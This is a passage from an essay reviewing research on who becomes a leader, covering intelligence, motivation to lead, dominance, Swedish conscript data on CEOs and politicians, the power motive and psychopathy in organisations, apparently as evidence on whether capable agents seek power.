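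The purest setting for studying who emerges as a leader is the leaderless group discussion, which employers and psychologists have used for more than sixty years. They give several people a problem, appoint no leader, and observe who takes over. *Who emerges as a leader?* (Ensari, Riggio and colleagues, 2011) combined 196 effect sizes from 45 studies of such discussions. The traits that stood out most were extraversion and an authoritarian personality, which includes respect for hierarchy and an expectation of obedience. *Leader emergence* (2008) found that narcissism also predicted emergence in four-person groups.

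### Do more intelligent people want to lead?

To find out whether intelligent people try harder to lead or only succeed more often, researchers have to measure the desire to lead separately from success. In 2001 the psychologists Kim-Yin Chan and Fritz Drasgow introduced a questionnaire measure called motivation to lead, and Braun et al. (2025) describe its three parts. People may want to lead because they are interested in leading, because they feel obliged to, or because they expect personal benefits. Gerald Ford's promise not to shirk a responsibility he hadn't sought would be an example of obligation. Chan and Drasgow scored the third part in reverse, as "noncalculative" motivation, so people with a high score are willing to lead without considering the personal benefits.

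Badura, Grijalva and colleagues (2020), in *Motivation to lead*, combined 1,154 effect sizes from 100 studies of these motives. The three types were only modestly correlated with one another. People who scored higher on them were generally more likely to emerge as leaders and generally performed better in the role. Using path analysis, which splits a correlation into routes that pass through other variables, Badura and colleagues found that motivation to lead partially explained how background characteristics, including cognitive ability and the five personality traits, relate to leadership.

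This is the nearest thing in the leadership literature to a test of whether intelligent people want power more. The finding is compatible with some such effect, but the effect is unlikely to be large. The contribution of a route through motivation is the product of its two links. Suppose that intelligence correlated at .20 with wanting to lead, and that wanting to lead had an effect of .30 on emergence. These numbers are only for illustration, but the route would then contribute .06, less than a third of the overall figure of .21. If intelligence correlated with motivation at .60, the route would contribute .18 and account for nearly the whole .21. Intelligence would then have to give almost no help to people who were already trying, which is hard to believe of something that helps people learn, plan and explain themselves. (Intelligence might also put teammates off, and that could hide a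 stronger effect on motivation.)

The type of motivation matters as well. Writers who expect capable agents to seek power usually think the agents will want it as a means to other goals. Of the three motives, calculation comes closest to this, but noncalculative people tended to emerge as leaders and do well. Perhaps groups can tell when a would-be leader is in it for the benefits. Calculating people may also reasonably turn down typical positions that bring a lot of extra work and little extra power. If so, the finding doesn't show whether they would seek a position with more power.

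Wanting to lead a team is only one way of wanting power. Someone who hopes to become rich, or to be the only engineer who understands the company's payment system, could score low on every part of the questionnaire. The questionnaire also doesn't define how much power is too much, so it can't distinguish ordinary willingness to do a job from power-seeking.

Motivation may still matter more than intelligence once people are well up a hierarchy. Marginal Revolution's *What makes for a good Royal Navy senior officer?* (2023) quotes a survey of the navy's 381 senior officers, with an 80% response rate. The survey found that differences in motivation predicted the officers' rate of advancement better than general intelligence or personality did. But the researchers measured motivation after the officers had advanced, and promotion can make people more motivated. The officers had also been through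 years of selection, so their intelligence scores probably varied less than the public's.

### How a group settles on a leader

When nobody appoints a leader, group members have to judge one another quickly. In a review of the research, Paunova contrasts two accounts of how they do this. On the achievement account, they judge one another's competence and accomplishments. On the ascription account, they respond to characteristics a person can't control, such as sex, age and height. Antonakis (2009), in *Predictors of leadership*, proposed an "ascription-actuality" theory that includes both what people believe a leader looks like and what actually makes leaders succeed.

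Dominant people gain influence partly because they seem competent, as Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff showed in *Why Do Dominant Personalities Attain Influence in Face-to-Face Groups?* (2009). In one of their studies, small groups of students solved mathematics problems together, so the researchers could check who was right. Teammates and outsiders watching on video both rated the more dominant members as better at mathematics, but those members' actual ability didn't account for the ratings. The dominant members spoke up sooner and offered more answers. On 94% of the problems, the group's final answer was the first one anybody suggested.

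This partly explains why perceived intelligence predicts leadership better than tested intelligence. If a dominant manner makes people look clever, ratings of cleverness are partly ratings of dominance. But the groups had little time to check anyone's work and little reason to care whether it was right. A team that has to live with its wrong answers for a year might learn to listen to less dominant members.

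People can also gain influence without dominance. *Two Ways to the Top* (2013), by Joey Cheng, Jessica Tracy and colleagues, compared dominance, or gaining influence through intimidation, with prestige, the respect that people freely give to someone whose skill or knowledge they value. Groups of students imagined that they had crash-landed on the moon and ranked equipment by how useful it would be for survival. Each student first made a private ranking, and then the group agreed on a joint one. The researchers measured each student's influence by how closely the joint ranking resembled that student's private one, so the measure didn't depend on anybody's opinion of who was influential.

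Both dominant and prestigious members had more influence by this measure, and teammates and outside observers also judged them more influential. Teammates liked the prestigious members but didn't much like the dominant ones, who had influence anyway. In a follow-up study, new participants watched clips of the discussions while a camera tracked their eyes, and they spent more time looking at the dominant and prestigious members.

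Prestige can bring power to a capable person who isn't seeking it. A surgeon whose colleagues keep asking for advice gains influence over the department even if she would prefer to be left alone. But prestige depends on others recognising the skill and expecting to benefit from it. Her colleagues can withdraw their respect if she turns out to be wrong or selfish.

The simplest predictor may be how much a person talks. In *Testing the babble hypothesis* (2020), Neil MacLaren and colleagues tested the idea that the quantity of someone's speech matters to a group, rather than its quality. Thirty-three groups of students did a computer simulation together and then named the people they saw as leaders. Those who spoke for longer got more nominations, even after the researchers controlled for intelligence, personality and gender. The researchers also tried to account for the possibility that people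 talk more because others already treat them as the leader. Being a man added about one nomination, which fits the ascription account.

These results fit the "babble" idea but don't prove its strong form. The researchers measured how intelligent the speakers were and how long they talked, but not how good their suggestions were, and a person with a useful plan needs time to explain it. The study does make it hard to maintain that talkers emerge as leaders only because they are more intelligent.

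### When more intelligence stops helping

A correlation describes a straight-line relation, so it can miss a curved one. In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton suggested that a leader can be too intelligent for the group. Antonakis, House and Simonton present his theory and what they describe as its first direct test in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2017).

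Simonton first modelled a group that wants only solutions to its problems. Each extra point of intelligence puts the leader ahead of more members, though the gains shrink near the top, where few people are left to overtake. He then assumed that members can't understand someone who is more than about one standard deviation above them in intelligence. Finally, he assumed that members more intelligent than the leader will criticise and undermine the leader.

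The best level of intelligence follows from these assumptions. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which the leader exceeds the group's average, and let Φ(z) be the proportion of members who score below the leader. The members who are less intelligent but can still follow make up Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1) of the group, and the potential critics make up 1 − Φ(z). Subtracting the critics from the followers gives

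2Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1) − 1,

which is highest when z = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2. A leader of average intelligence has 34% of the group as followers and 50% as critics. At 1.2 standard deviations above average, the figures are 31% and 12%. At two standard deviations the critics have almost vanished, at 2%, but only 14% of the group can still follow.

The best IQ for a leader depends on the group, because it should be about 18 points (1.2 standard deviations) above the group's average. For a leader of office workers who average 106, that is about 124, and for a leader of physicists it would be considerably higher.

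To test this, Antonakis and colleagues studied 379 middle managers, mostly from seven multinational companies, and had complete data for 171 of them. The managers took a supervised 12-minute intelligence test. About eight people per manager, mostly subordinates but also peers and a superior, rated how often the manager showed various kinds of leadership behaviour. Ratings of good leadership rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. This curve appeared for eight of the ten kinds of effective leadership studied. The straight-line effect of intelligence added only about half a percentage point to the explained variance, while the curve added another 3.4 points. A researcher who tested only for a straight line would have concluded that intelligence hardly mattered, although it mattered a good deal for managers below the peak.

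The downward part of the curve is less certain than the rest. The managers' average IQ was about 111 and their scores were roughly normally distributed, so only about 38 of the 171 would have been above 120 and about ten above 130. The theory also implied that very intelligent managers would get higher ratings for ineffective styles, such as avoiding decisions, but the data didn't support that.

More importantly, the study measured what other people thought of the managers. Antonakis and colleagues say that a very intelligent manager might get good results but poor ratings. They cite research on American presidents in which estimated intelligence correlated at .55 with historians' ratings of performance, although the brightest presidents had won office by the narrowest margins. They also expect the peak to be much higher for chief executives, whose work focuses more on tasks and less on relationships.

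The finding offers some support to people who, like Patel, point out that physicists don't run the world, since someone far more intelligent than the average member of the public may find it hard to persuade the public. But the theory assumes that bright leaders don't simplify what they say, because some listeners would find it condescending and others would find it unsophisticated. If a leader can explain a difficult plan in plain words without annoying anybody, that assumption fails, and more intelligence is again an advantage, or at least harmless. Explaining things well is itself a capability, so the ceiling may apply to people who are much better at reasoning than at communicating.

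### Students, ratings and causes

Many of the laboratory groups consist of students. Hoffman and colleagues found that traits and skills were less strongly related to effectiveness among student leaders, with an average correlation of .22, than among middle and upper managers (.26) or low-level managers (.33). This is the reverse of what we would expect if student samples exaggerated the importance of traits because students who have just met have little else to go on. The correlation could be lower for middle and upper managers than for low-level managers because of range restriction, since earlier promotions have already removed many of the people who lack the relevant traits. Hoffman and colleagues also suggest that luck and outside events may have more influence on results at the top. For intelligence, the leader's level made no difference to the correlation.

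Short tasks are a second worry, because a confident manner may impress people less over time. Some evidence suggests that the main traits continue to matter for at least a few months. *Leadership as an emergent group process* followed 41 students on a three-month study-abroad programme that involved a lot of group work, and asked them at three points whom they saw as leaders. Peers nominated the students who scored higher on extraversion, openness and conscientiousness. However, this was one small group, and three months is short compared with a career.

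Other people's ratings are the right measure of who emerges as a leader, because a group's opinion is what gives the leader power over it. Ratings can mislead when the question is who leads well. Hoffman and colleagues found that dominance, self-confidence and achievement motivation were more strongly related to ratings of effectiveness than to objective measures, while cognitive ability was more strongly related to objective measures.

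This seems to conflict with the finding by Judge and colleagues that intelligence correlated equally well with both kinds of measure. The two may be compatible, because their average for perceptual measures could include studies in which the same people rated both the leader's intelligence and the leader's performance, which would raise it. Antonakis and colleagues, using figures from the same meta-analysis, report a corrected correlation of only .17 when researchers use a proper intelligence test and ask for ratings of leadership.

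The hardest problem is working out what causes what. A person who has led teams for ten years may have become more assertive as a result, and averaging a hundred studies with this problem doesn't remove it. Antonakis and colleagues argue that omitted variables and measurement error can push an estimate in either direction, so a meta-analysis of badly designed studies can't show how much a trait matters.

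Running a team is unlikely to raise anyone's score on a reasoning test by much, so reverse causation is somewhat less of a concern for intelligence than for personality. This makes it easier to interpret the modest correlation between intelligence and leadership as an effect of the trait than the larger correlation for dominance.

Zaccaro objects that researchers usually study traits one at a time and rarely test combinations. The long-range-goals hypothesis is about a combination, so separate average correlations for intelligence and ambition can't show whether it is true.

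## Long-term studies of who rises in politics and business

Long-term studies make it easier to tell whether a trait helped people rise, because researchers measure the trait early and look up their careers years later. The largest such studies come from Sweden, where the armed forces tested nearly every young man and kept the results.

### Swedish conscripts at 18

Military service was compulsory, and conscripts spent two days on tests, usually at 18, before university or a career could affect their scores. A written test measured reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. A psychologist then interviewed each man and gave him a higher score if he seemed outgoing, persistent, emotionally stable and willing to take responsibility. Economists call the first score cognitive ability and the second noncognitive ability. Both scores run from 1 to 9 and average about 5,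 and one point is roughly half a standard deviation.

The interview is closer to a measure of disposition than the written test is, but it doesn't measure a desire for power. Psychologists gave conscripts no credit for being keen to serve, and could count it against them. They had also seen each conscript's cognitive score and school grades before the interview, so clever conscripts may have impressed them partly because they expected to be impressed.

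### Chief executives

*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) matched these scores with company records for about 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978. About 26,000 of them were chief executives at some point between 2004 and 2010, mostly of small firms. Only 148 ran a company with more than 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion) in assets.

At 18, the median head of one of these large companies had scored higher than 83% of men on the cognitive test and 92% in the interview, and he was taller than 74% of them. More than 200,000 men in the sample scored higher than he did on the cognitive test. Physicians had a higher average cognitive score than the heads of large companies (7.5 against 7.2), and engineers had almost the same average (7.1). The groups differed more in the interview, where the executives averaged 7.4, the physicians 6.4 and the engineers 5.9.

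Adams and colleagues combined the three measures, weighting each by how well it predicted becoming chief executive of a firm of any size. The interview got 58% of the weight, the cognitive test 31% and height 12%. They calculated that an extra centimetre of height was worth about 0.9 IQ points. The median head of a large company had a higher combined score than 95% of men. More than 60,000 men scored higher than he did, and almost none of them ran a large company. Half of these posts went to the top 5% or so of men, so a man in that group was roughly ten times as likely as the average man to get one, though his chance was still only about 1 in 800.

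Many of these men probably never wanted the job. But about 18,000 of them worked in corporate management, including 3,610 who ran smaller companies, and Adams and colleagues doubt that most of these managers would have turned down a bigger post. The count overstates how many able men never get the job, because it covers only seven years and the youngest men were in their mid-twenties when it began.

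Cognitive ability mattered more among men who were already chief executives. It predicted the size of a man's company about as well as the interview score did, and his pay slightly better. Perhaps an outgoing, persistent man can become chief executive of a small firm without being especially clever, while the owners of large firms look for cleverness too. Even so, the three traits and controls for age and year together accounted for only about 7% of the variation in company size.

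Antonakis and colleagues found that middle managers' ratings fell once IQ passed about 120. But in Sweden, Adams and colleagues found that chief executives' pay kept rising roughly in line with cognitive ability, even across four groups within the top 4% of scorers. Pay isn't the same as subordinates' approval, so both findings could be right.

### Politicians

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used the same military records to study politics. It covered more than 200,000 people who stood for municipal councils or the national parliament between 1982 and 2010, of whom about 50,000 won a seat. Test scores were available only for the men born between 1951 and 1980. This table shows how far each group's average score was above the average for all men, in standard deviations calculated from the paper's published averages.

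| Group | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Stood for a council but lost | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Won a council seat | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Mayor | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Member of parliament | 0.84 | 0.88 |

The leadership score comes from the psychologist's interview. Only men who scored at least 5 on the cognitive test received a leadership score, so the comparison in the last column leaves out the lowest scorers.

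Because the study includes losing candidates, we can separate seeking office from winning it. Winners and losers together were about 0.3 standard deviations above average in cognitive ability, so more intelligent men were somewhat more likely to stand. The gap was nearly three times as large for members of parliament, so most of the difference between them and the public appeared after people had decided to stand.

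That pattern fits the disposition hypothesis better than the capability hypothesis, since intelligence seems to have been linked more closely to winning a seat than to standing for one. But standing for a Swedish council is a weak sign of wanting power. Parties need long lists, and someone near the bottom may be standing as a favour to the party. Parties also decide whom to nominate, so even the losing candidates had passed one round of selection.

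Parties also did much of the later selecting. Voters choose mainly between ranked party lists, and few candidates win by overtaking someone higher on their own list. Candidates ranked first had the highest average scores, and scores fell fairly steadily down to eighth place. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that parties notice which members make good arguments and proposals, though they didn't test this directly.

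In Sweden, even parties with almost no chance of filling a full-time post attracted councillors who were considerably brighter than the local average. Standard economic models predict instead that able people will avoid politics because they can earn more elsewhere. Swedish politicians did have high earnings before taking office, and most councillors are paid only for the time they spend in meetings. The councillors in these parties presumably cared about policy, or enjoyed politics, enough to give up their evenings for it.

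More power didn't always go with higher scores. According to Dal Bó and colleagues, Swedes commonly see mayors as more influential than ordinary members of parliament, but the mayors had lower average scores. Academic economists had a higher average cognitive score (7.0) than the heads of companies with at least 250 employees (6.7), but their average leadership score was about the same as local councillors'. Patel's remark about physicists would also apply to Swedish economists.

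### Why a modest correlation produces above-average leaders

These leaders' high scores fit well with the modest correlation between intelligence and leadership that Judge and colleagues found. A small group at the extreme of one scale will usually be well above average on any other scale that correlates with it.

Suppose we could rank everyone by power and pick the top one in a thousand. If power follows a normal distribution, this group's average power will be about 3.37 standard deviations above the mean. This number is the selection intensity, i. If p is the proportion selected, z is the cut-off in standard deviations and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at that point, then

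i = φ(z) / p.

For one in a thousand, z is 3.09 and φ(z) is 0.00337, so i = 0.00337 / 0.001 = 3.37. The group's expected level on a trait that has a correlation of r with power is

expected trait level = r × i.

With a correlation of .27, a selection intensity of 3.37 gives an expected IQ of nearly 114, about 0.9 standard deviations above the mean (.27 × 3.37). The intensity rises slowly as the group gets smaller. For the most powerful one in a million, it would be about 4.95, and the expected IQ would be 120. Millions of people are more intelligent than that, so we should expect nearly all of the most intelligent people to have less power than the rulers.

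The formula also predicts power from intelligence. The most intelligent one in a thousand should be about 0.9 standard deviations above average in power, which would put a typical member of the group ahead of roughly 82% of people. That is a real advantage, but far less power than rulers have. So if intelligence helps people modestly in gaining power, we would expect the cleverest people to seldom rule, as we observe.

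The Swedish chief executives allow a rough check. The last three columns are in standard deviations above the average man.

| Chief executives of | Share of men | Selection intensity | Predicted from r = .27 | Actual cognitive score | Actual interview score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 1 in 49 | 2.41 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Firms with assets over 1 billion kronor | 1 in 1,550 | 3.49 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 1.10 |
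| Firms with assets over 10 billion kronor | 1 in 8,600 | 3.92 | 1.06 | 1.04 | 1.30 |

The prediction for large companies is very close, but partly by luck. The figure of .27 comes mostly from studies of small groups and ordinary managers. With the less heavily corrected figure of .21, the prediction for the largest firms would be 0.82. The Swedish scores also contain measurement error, so the true gap is probably somewhat larger than 1.04.

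The calculation also assumes that the chief executives are the most powerful men in the sample. This is clearly wrong for small firms, since the owner of a ten-person workshop may have less power than a division head at a carmaker, and this error may be why the prediction is too high in the first row. The assumption isn't quite right for the largest firms either, because the sample also includes generals and cabinet ministers. But the implied correlation doesn't depend much on it. The 349 members of parliament are about 1 in 20,000 Swedish adults, and their cognitive score implies a correlation of about .20. If ten times as many people had comparable power, it would rise only to about .24.

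Finally, the formula assumes that power rises steadily with the trait across the whole scale, which we can test against the spread of the executives' scores. With a correlation of .27, about 10 of the 148 heads of large companies should have scored 4 or lower on the cognitive test, as 35% of all men did, but only one had. About 36 should have had the top score of 9, but only 25 did. So low scores almost ruled a man out, while very high scores helped less than the formula predicts. Adams and colleagues similarly describe the traits as apparently necessary but not sufficient. Men with the top score were still about four times as likely as the average man to run a large company, so there is no sign that high intelligence hurt their chances. Some of the missing top scorers may have preferred other careers, such as medicine, since 28% of physicians had the top score.

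### Family, education and luck

Dal Bó and colleagues compared politicians with their siblings to see how much family background mattered. Councillors' lead over their brothers was 70% as large as their lead over the public on the cognitive test, and 78% as large on the leadership score. If parties had chosen people only for their family background, the politicians would have had no such lead over their brothers.

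Councillors and mayors also came from ordinary homes. On average, their fathers ranked almost exactly where other people's fathers did in the income distribution. Dal Bó and colleagues call the social representation "remarkably even", but it was less even in parliament, where about 24% of members had a father in the highest occupational class, compared with 10% of the public. Doctors and the heads of large companies were even more likely to have had a father with a high income.

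Family matters most directly when control of a company is inherited. Heirs who ran a family firm were only 0.3 standard deviations above average in cognitive ability, half the figure for chief executives of firms that weren't family-owned. Founders scored about the same as heirs, which suggests that starting a successful business depends heavily on things the military didn't measure, such as a good idea or a willingness to take risks.

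Education is harder to separate from ability. More than half of the heads of large companies had at least a master's degree, compared with about 11% of all men. But cleverer people stay in education longer, and a degree may then give them opportunities that ability alone wouldn't. When Adams and colleagues used both education and cognitive ability to predict chief executives' pay, the apparent effect of education fell by about a third and that of cognitive ability by more than half. Studies that attribute the whole advantage to one of them are probably counting some of the other's effect. About 14% of the heads of large companies had no education beyond secondary school, so a degree wasn't essential.

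Neither team measured luck. Adams and colleagues suggest that an early internship or a useful acquaintance could put one man permanently ahead of an equally talented rival. This is plausible, but whatever the test scores fail to explain also includes ambition, social skill and years of relevant experience. Ambition is the most important omission, because we can't tell from the Swedish data whether the 18,000 able managers tried for the top job and failed or were content where they were.

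### The power motive

Some psychologists have tried to measure the desire for power without asking about it, on the theory that people don't fully know their own motives. They show someone a few ambiguous pictures, such as two people talking in an office, and ask for a short story about each. Trained scorers then look for power imagery, such as characters trying to control, persuade or impress others, taking forceful action, giving help that nobody asked for, or provoking strong emotions. "She wanted the board to remember her speech" would count, but "she finished the report early" would not. Scorers usually report the number of images per thousand words to make texts of different lengths comparable.

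Two trained scorers usually agree well. The standard measure is twice the number of images that both scorers found, divided by the sum of their separate counts. If one scorer marks 40 images, the other marks 44 and they agree on 36, the result is 72/84, or about .86. Researchers commonly require at least .85. But even when scorers agree, the same person's score can change considerably between sittings. David Winter and Abigail Stewart showed in 1977 that this was partly due to the instructions, because people thought they were supposed to invent different stories the second time. Scores were more stable when the researchers told people they could repeat themselves.

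David McClelland and Richard Boyatzis used this method in *Leadership Motive Pattern and Long-Term Success in Management* (1982). AT&T, the American telephone company, had collected stories from its new managers, and McClelland and Boyatzis compared the stories with the levels the managers had reached 8 and 16 years later. They looked for a combination of at least a moderate power motive, a weaker need for friendly relationships, and self-restraint. They measured self-restraint by counting how often the word "not" appeared in the stories, which was an established method.

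Nontechnical managers with this combination tended to rise further over both periods. Among managers with engineering responsibilities, it made no detectable difference. Perhaps AT&T promoted engineers mainly for their technical skill, so wanting influence helped them less. If so, the organisation's rules helped determine whether the motive led to power.

The achievement motive, the desire to do things well, was linked to success only at the lower levels of AT&T's nontechnical management. McClelland (2003), in *Power is the great motivator*, attributes this to the fact that people with a strong achievement motive want to do things themselves and get quick, concrete feedback. A senior manager has to work through other people and may wait years for results. This matters for the long-range-goals hypothesis because it suggests that someone can care a lot about results without being drawn to positions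 of power.

The AT&T study is the best evidence in this section that a desire for power helps people gain it, because the men wrote their stories long before they were promoted. But it covers only men at one company who began their careers in the mid-twentieth century. McClelland and Boyatzis also studied a combination of traits that included self-restraint, so their result doesn't show that the most power-hungry managers did best.

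In a 1987 study, Winter applied the same kind of scoring to American presidents' first inaugural addresses. Presidents whose speeches contained more power imagery tended to get higher ratings from historians and were also more likely to take the country into war. A president's margin of victory was related instead to how closely his mix of motives matched the mix researchers had found in popular writing of the time.

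An inaugural address is weaker evidence than a private story. Speechwriters may have drafted much of it, and a president who takes office during a crisis has good reason to use forceful language whatever his personality. Scorers can find motives in almost any text, including academic literature about leadership (Kehr and Graff, 2023), so the motives they find in a speech may not be the president's own. Winter's study also included only presidents, so it can't show whether they want power more than the candidates they beat. Gerald Ford, who became president without seeking the office, never gave an inaugural address, so he can't be scored on this measure.

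### Aggression and generosity

In two studies published in 2020, Cameron Anderson, Daron Sharps, Christopher Soto and Oliver John tested the common belief that selfish and aggressive people have an advantage in gaining power. The studies compared people's personality scores from before they started their careers with how much power they had at work about 14 years later. They focused mainly on disagreeableness, a tendency to be quarrelsome, selfish and manipulative.

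Disagreeable people had gained no more power than anyone else in either study. This was true of both men and women, even in organisations with a harsh, competitive culture. Extraverted people had gained more power. Judge and colleagues also found almost no correlation between agreeableness and emerging as a leader, but in these two studies people took the personality test years before the outcome.

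In the second study, Anderson and his co-authors also asked colleagues how the participants behaved at work. Disagreeable people behaved more aggressively, for instance by intimidating others, which was associated with having more power. They were also less generous and helpful, which was associated with having less power. As a made-up example, suppose disagreeableness has an effect of .30 on aggressive behaviour and −.30 on generous behaviour, and each has an effect of .20 on power. The effect through aggression is then .30 × .20 = .06 and the effect through generosity is −.30 × .20 = −.06, so the total effect is zero.

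Both kinds of behaviour plausibly matter. A manager who shouts at people in meetings may get her way because they are afraid to object, but she will have few allies when a promotion depends on their support. The colleagues described behaviour and power at about the same time, though, so some people may have become aggressive because they already had power and could get away with it. This makes the explanation less certain than the overall result.

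The desire for power may also affect who gains it, even though disagreeableness had no effect on average, because someone can want power and pursue it by being helpful, like a politician who remembers everybody's name. And selfish people were as likely as generous people to gain power, so the workplaces in these studies weren't keeping them out.

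## Psychopathy and narcissism in organisations

Disagreeable people gained no extra power in the studies by Anderson and his colleagues, but many people believe that more extreme personalities do, and that psychopaths are especially common at the top of large companies. If they are right, that would favour the disposition hypothesis, since a person can be ruthless or crave admiration at any level of intelligence.

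Psychopathy is a personality pattern that includes shallow emotions, a lack of remorse and a readiness to manipulate people. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance and a need for admiration. People have both traits to varying degrees, and few of the managers in this research would meet a clinical threshold for either.

### What psychopathy is and how psychologists measure it

The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley shaped the modern idea of psychopathy in the 1940s, arguing that someone could have a psychopathic personality without committing a crime. Psychologists still disagree about what to include. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández et al., 2022) compares several current models, including one that divides psychopathy into boldness, meanness and disinhibition. Boldness is social confidence, calmness under stress and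 a tolerance of danger. Meanness is a lack of concern for other people and a willingness to exploit them, and disinhibition is poor impulse control. A manager closing a factory is bold if she can face the angry workers calmly, mean if she doesn't care what happens to them, and disinhibited if she announces the closure on a whim.

Most companies want bold leaders. A study that adds the three scores together may therefore link psychopathy to leadership only because confident people tend to lead.

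The best-established measure of psychopathy is the Psychopathy Checklist, which the psychologist Robert Hare developed by studying prisoners. An assessor interviews the person, studies their records and gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of 20 features, such as superficial charm, lack of remorse and impulsivity. Researchers usually classify someone who scores at least 30 out of 40 as a psychopath. Male offenders average about 22.

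Questionnaires are cheaper, but they rely on people to describe themselves honestly. Their cut-offs are also often set relative to the average score. A common scoring system sets the average at 50 and the standard deviation at 10. If scores follow a normal distribution and researchers count everyone who scores 65 or more, about 6.7% of the public will qualify, even if everyone is harmless. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 samples and estimated that 1.2% of adults are psychopaths by the Checklist or its shorter versions, but 5.4% by other methods.

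Colleagues' ratings are a third option. *Can Psychopathy Be Adaptive at Work?* introduced a short measure of boldness, meanness and disinhibition that managers can use to rate themselves and colleagues can use to rate them. Colleagues notice bullying that a manager wouldn't admit to. But they can't see whether she feels remorse, and if they dislike her, they may rate her badly on everything.

### A study of 203 corporate professionals

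Companies seldom let researchers assess their managers for psychopathy. The psychologist Paul Babiak had access because he was a consultant to seven companies in the United States. *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010) reported on 203 people whom these companies had chosen for management development programmes. Most were already managers or executives.

Babiak scored all of them on the Checklist himself. He used his notes from meetings with the participants and with their bosses, colleagues and subordinates, and he had observed some participants for up to two years. He left out two items about criminal history that didn't apply and scaled up the rest.

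Most participants had hardly any psychopathic features, and 80% scored between 0 and 3. Eight people, or 3.9%, scored 30 or more. With so few cases, the true share among similar professionals could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. To compare the sample with the public, Babiak and colleagues converted the scores to the Checklist's shorter version. About 3% of the professionals reached the threshold on that scale, compared with 0.2% of a community sample of 514 people. The ratio is large, but it is based on about six professionals and one person in the community sample. The average professional scored slightly lower than the average person in the community sample.

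The companies had also collected their own ratings of many of the participants. Bosses usually wrote the performance appraisals, and five to ten people who worked with each participant gave the other ratings.

| Company's rating | Correlation with psychopathy score |
|---|---|
| Communication skills | .33 |
| Strategic thinking | .30 |
| Creativity | .27 |
| Leadership skills | .04 |
| Performance appraisal | −.41 |
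| Management style | −.49 |
| Being a team player | −.71 |

People with more psychopathic traits made a better impression on those around them, who also judged their work to be worse. Babiak and colleagues concluded that psychopathy has more to do with "style than with substance".

The correlation between psychopathy and rank in this study was .02, although a digest in The Psychologist cites the study as evidence that high scorers tended to hold higher positions. High scorers were also no more likely to be on the companies' lists of people with high potential. But their poor appraisals hadn't held them back, which needs explaining. The nine people who scored 25 or more included two vice-presidents and two directors. Perhaps charm helped their careers about as much as bad management hurt them, much as the effects of aggression and a lack of generosity cancelled out in the studies by Anderson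 and his co-authors.

The true negative correlations may be weaker than reported. Babiak talked to the participants' bosses and subordinates before scoring the participants for psychopathy, so the same complaints could have raised a manager's score and lowered the company's rating of that manager. The companies had also picked everyone in the sample as worth training, so the study can't show whether psychopathic people were more likely than others to get that far.

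### The claim that one in five chief executives is a psychopath

In September 2016 the forensic psychologist Nathan Brooks spoke about psychopathy in business at a congress in Melbourne. The Australian Psychological Society's *Corporate psychopaths common and can wreak havoc in business, researcher says* announced his findings, including a study in which 21% of 261 supply chain management professionals had clinically significant levels of psychopathic traits.

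These people bought and shipped goods for companies, and nothing in the announcement suggests that they were chief executives. But the announcement began by discussing the "upper echelons" of business, and some journalists reported the finding as if it were about chief executives, as in the headline "1 in 5 CEOs is a psychopath, study finds" (quoted in Iowa State University, 2018).

The announcement also described 21% as comparable to the rate in prisons, but the two figures come from different methods. According to Sanz-García and colleagues, the study counted everyone who scored 65 or more on the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, a self-report questionnaire. The prison figures come from the Checklist, on which 15.7% of a large sample of male prisoners in North America scored as psychopaths. If about 6.7% of the public would reach the questionnaire's cut-off, the supply chain professionals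 were about three times as likely as other people to reach it.

Even that ratio may make the difference seem larger than it is. If scores follow a normal distribution, a group whose average is only 0.7 standard deviations above the public's would have 21% of its members over the cutoff. Respondents also score points for fearlessness, social influence and resistance to stress. People who negotiate with suppliers for a living could score well above average on those traits without being especially callous.

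The suggestion that as many as one in five corporate executives have psychopathic features appeared in two publications, which makes its status easy to misreport. The study is a 2016 book chapter, *Problem personalities in the workplace*, by Katarina Fritzon, Bailey and colleagues. Brooks and Fritzon also gave the figure in a review article, which a journal retracted in June 2017. Fritzon told Retraction Watch (2018) that she had paraphrased another student's dissertation because she mistook its pages for Brooks's. The problem she described was in a passage about existing theory and didn't involve the data.

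Bond University's page for the chapter shows no retraction, and Brooks, Fritzon and colleagues (2020) still cite it in *Criminal and Noncriminal Psychopathy*, so it would be wrong to say that the journal retracted the study of 261 people. But that study never supported a claim about chief executives. According to Big Think, the co-author Simon Croom gave a lower figure in 2021, saying that 12% of senior corporate leaders display a range of psychopathic traits.

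### Psychopathy and leadership across many studies

*Shall we serve the dark lords?* (2019), a meta-analysis by Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé, drew on 92 datasets, according to Medical News Today. People with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders. Once in charge, they were slightly less effective, and their employees strongly disliked them. Credé told Iowa State University that the team had found "nothing to suggest every executive suite is staffed by psychopaths".

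In their summary, Landay and Harms say that men with psychopathic tendencies were more likely to become leaders, while women with these tendencies were less likely to be rated well as leaders. They see this as a double standard that rewards men and punishes women for the same behaviour. That may be right, but it compares men's chances of becoming leaders with women's ratings as leaders. A direct test would compare men and women with the same traits on both measures.

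Landay and Harms also found signs that leaders do best with a moderate level of psychopathic tendencies. They suggest that a little boldness helps a leader make hard decisions when other people are afraid to, while recklessness and nastiness make employees fearful and less productive.

*Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life* surveyed 3,387 people and found that total psychopathy scores correlated at .13 with the number of leadership positions people had held. The correlation was .15 for fearless dominance, which is close to boldness, and only .05 for coldheartedness. So most of this small link seems to come from confidence and calmness, and very little from not caring about others.

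*Predicting Leader Emergence with Bright and Dark Traits* (2019) supports the same conclusion. Leaders in the study were less Machiavellian (cynical and manipulative) than other people. When the researchers tested nine traits together, only extraversion, openness and dominance predicted who was a leader.

### Narcissism and first impressions

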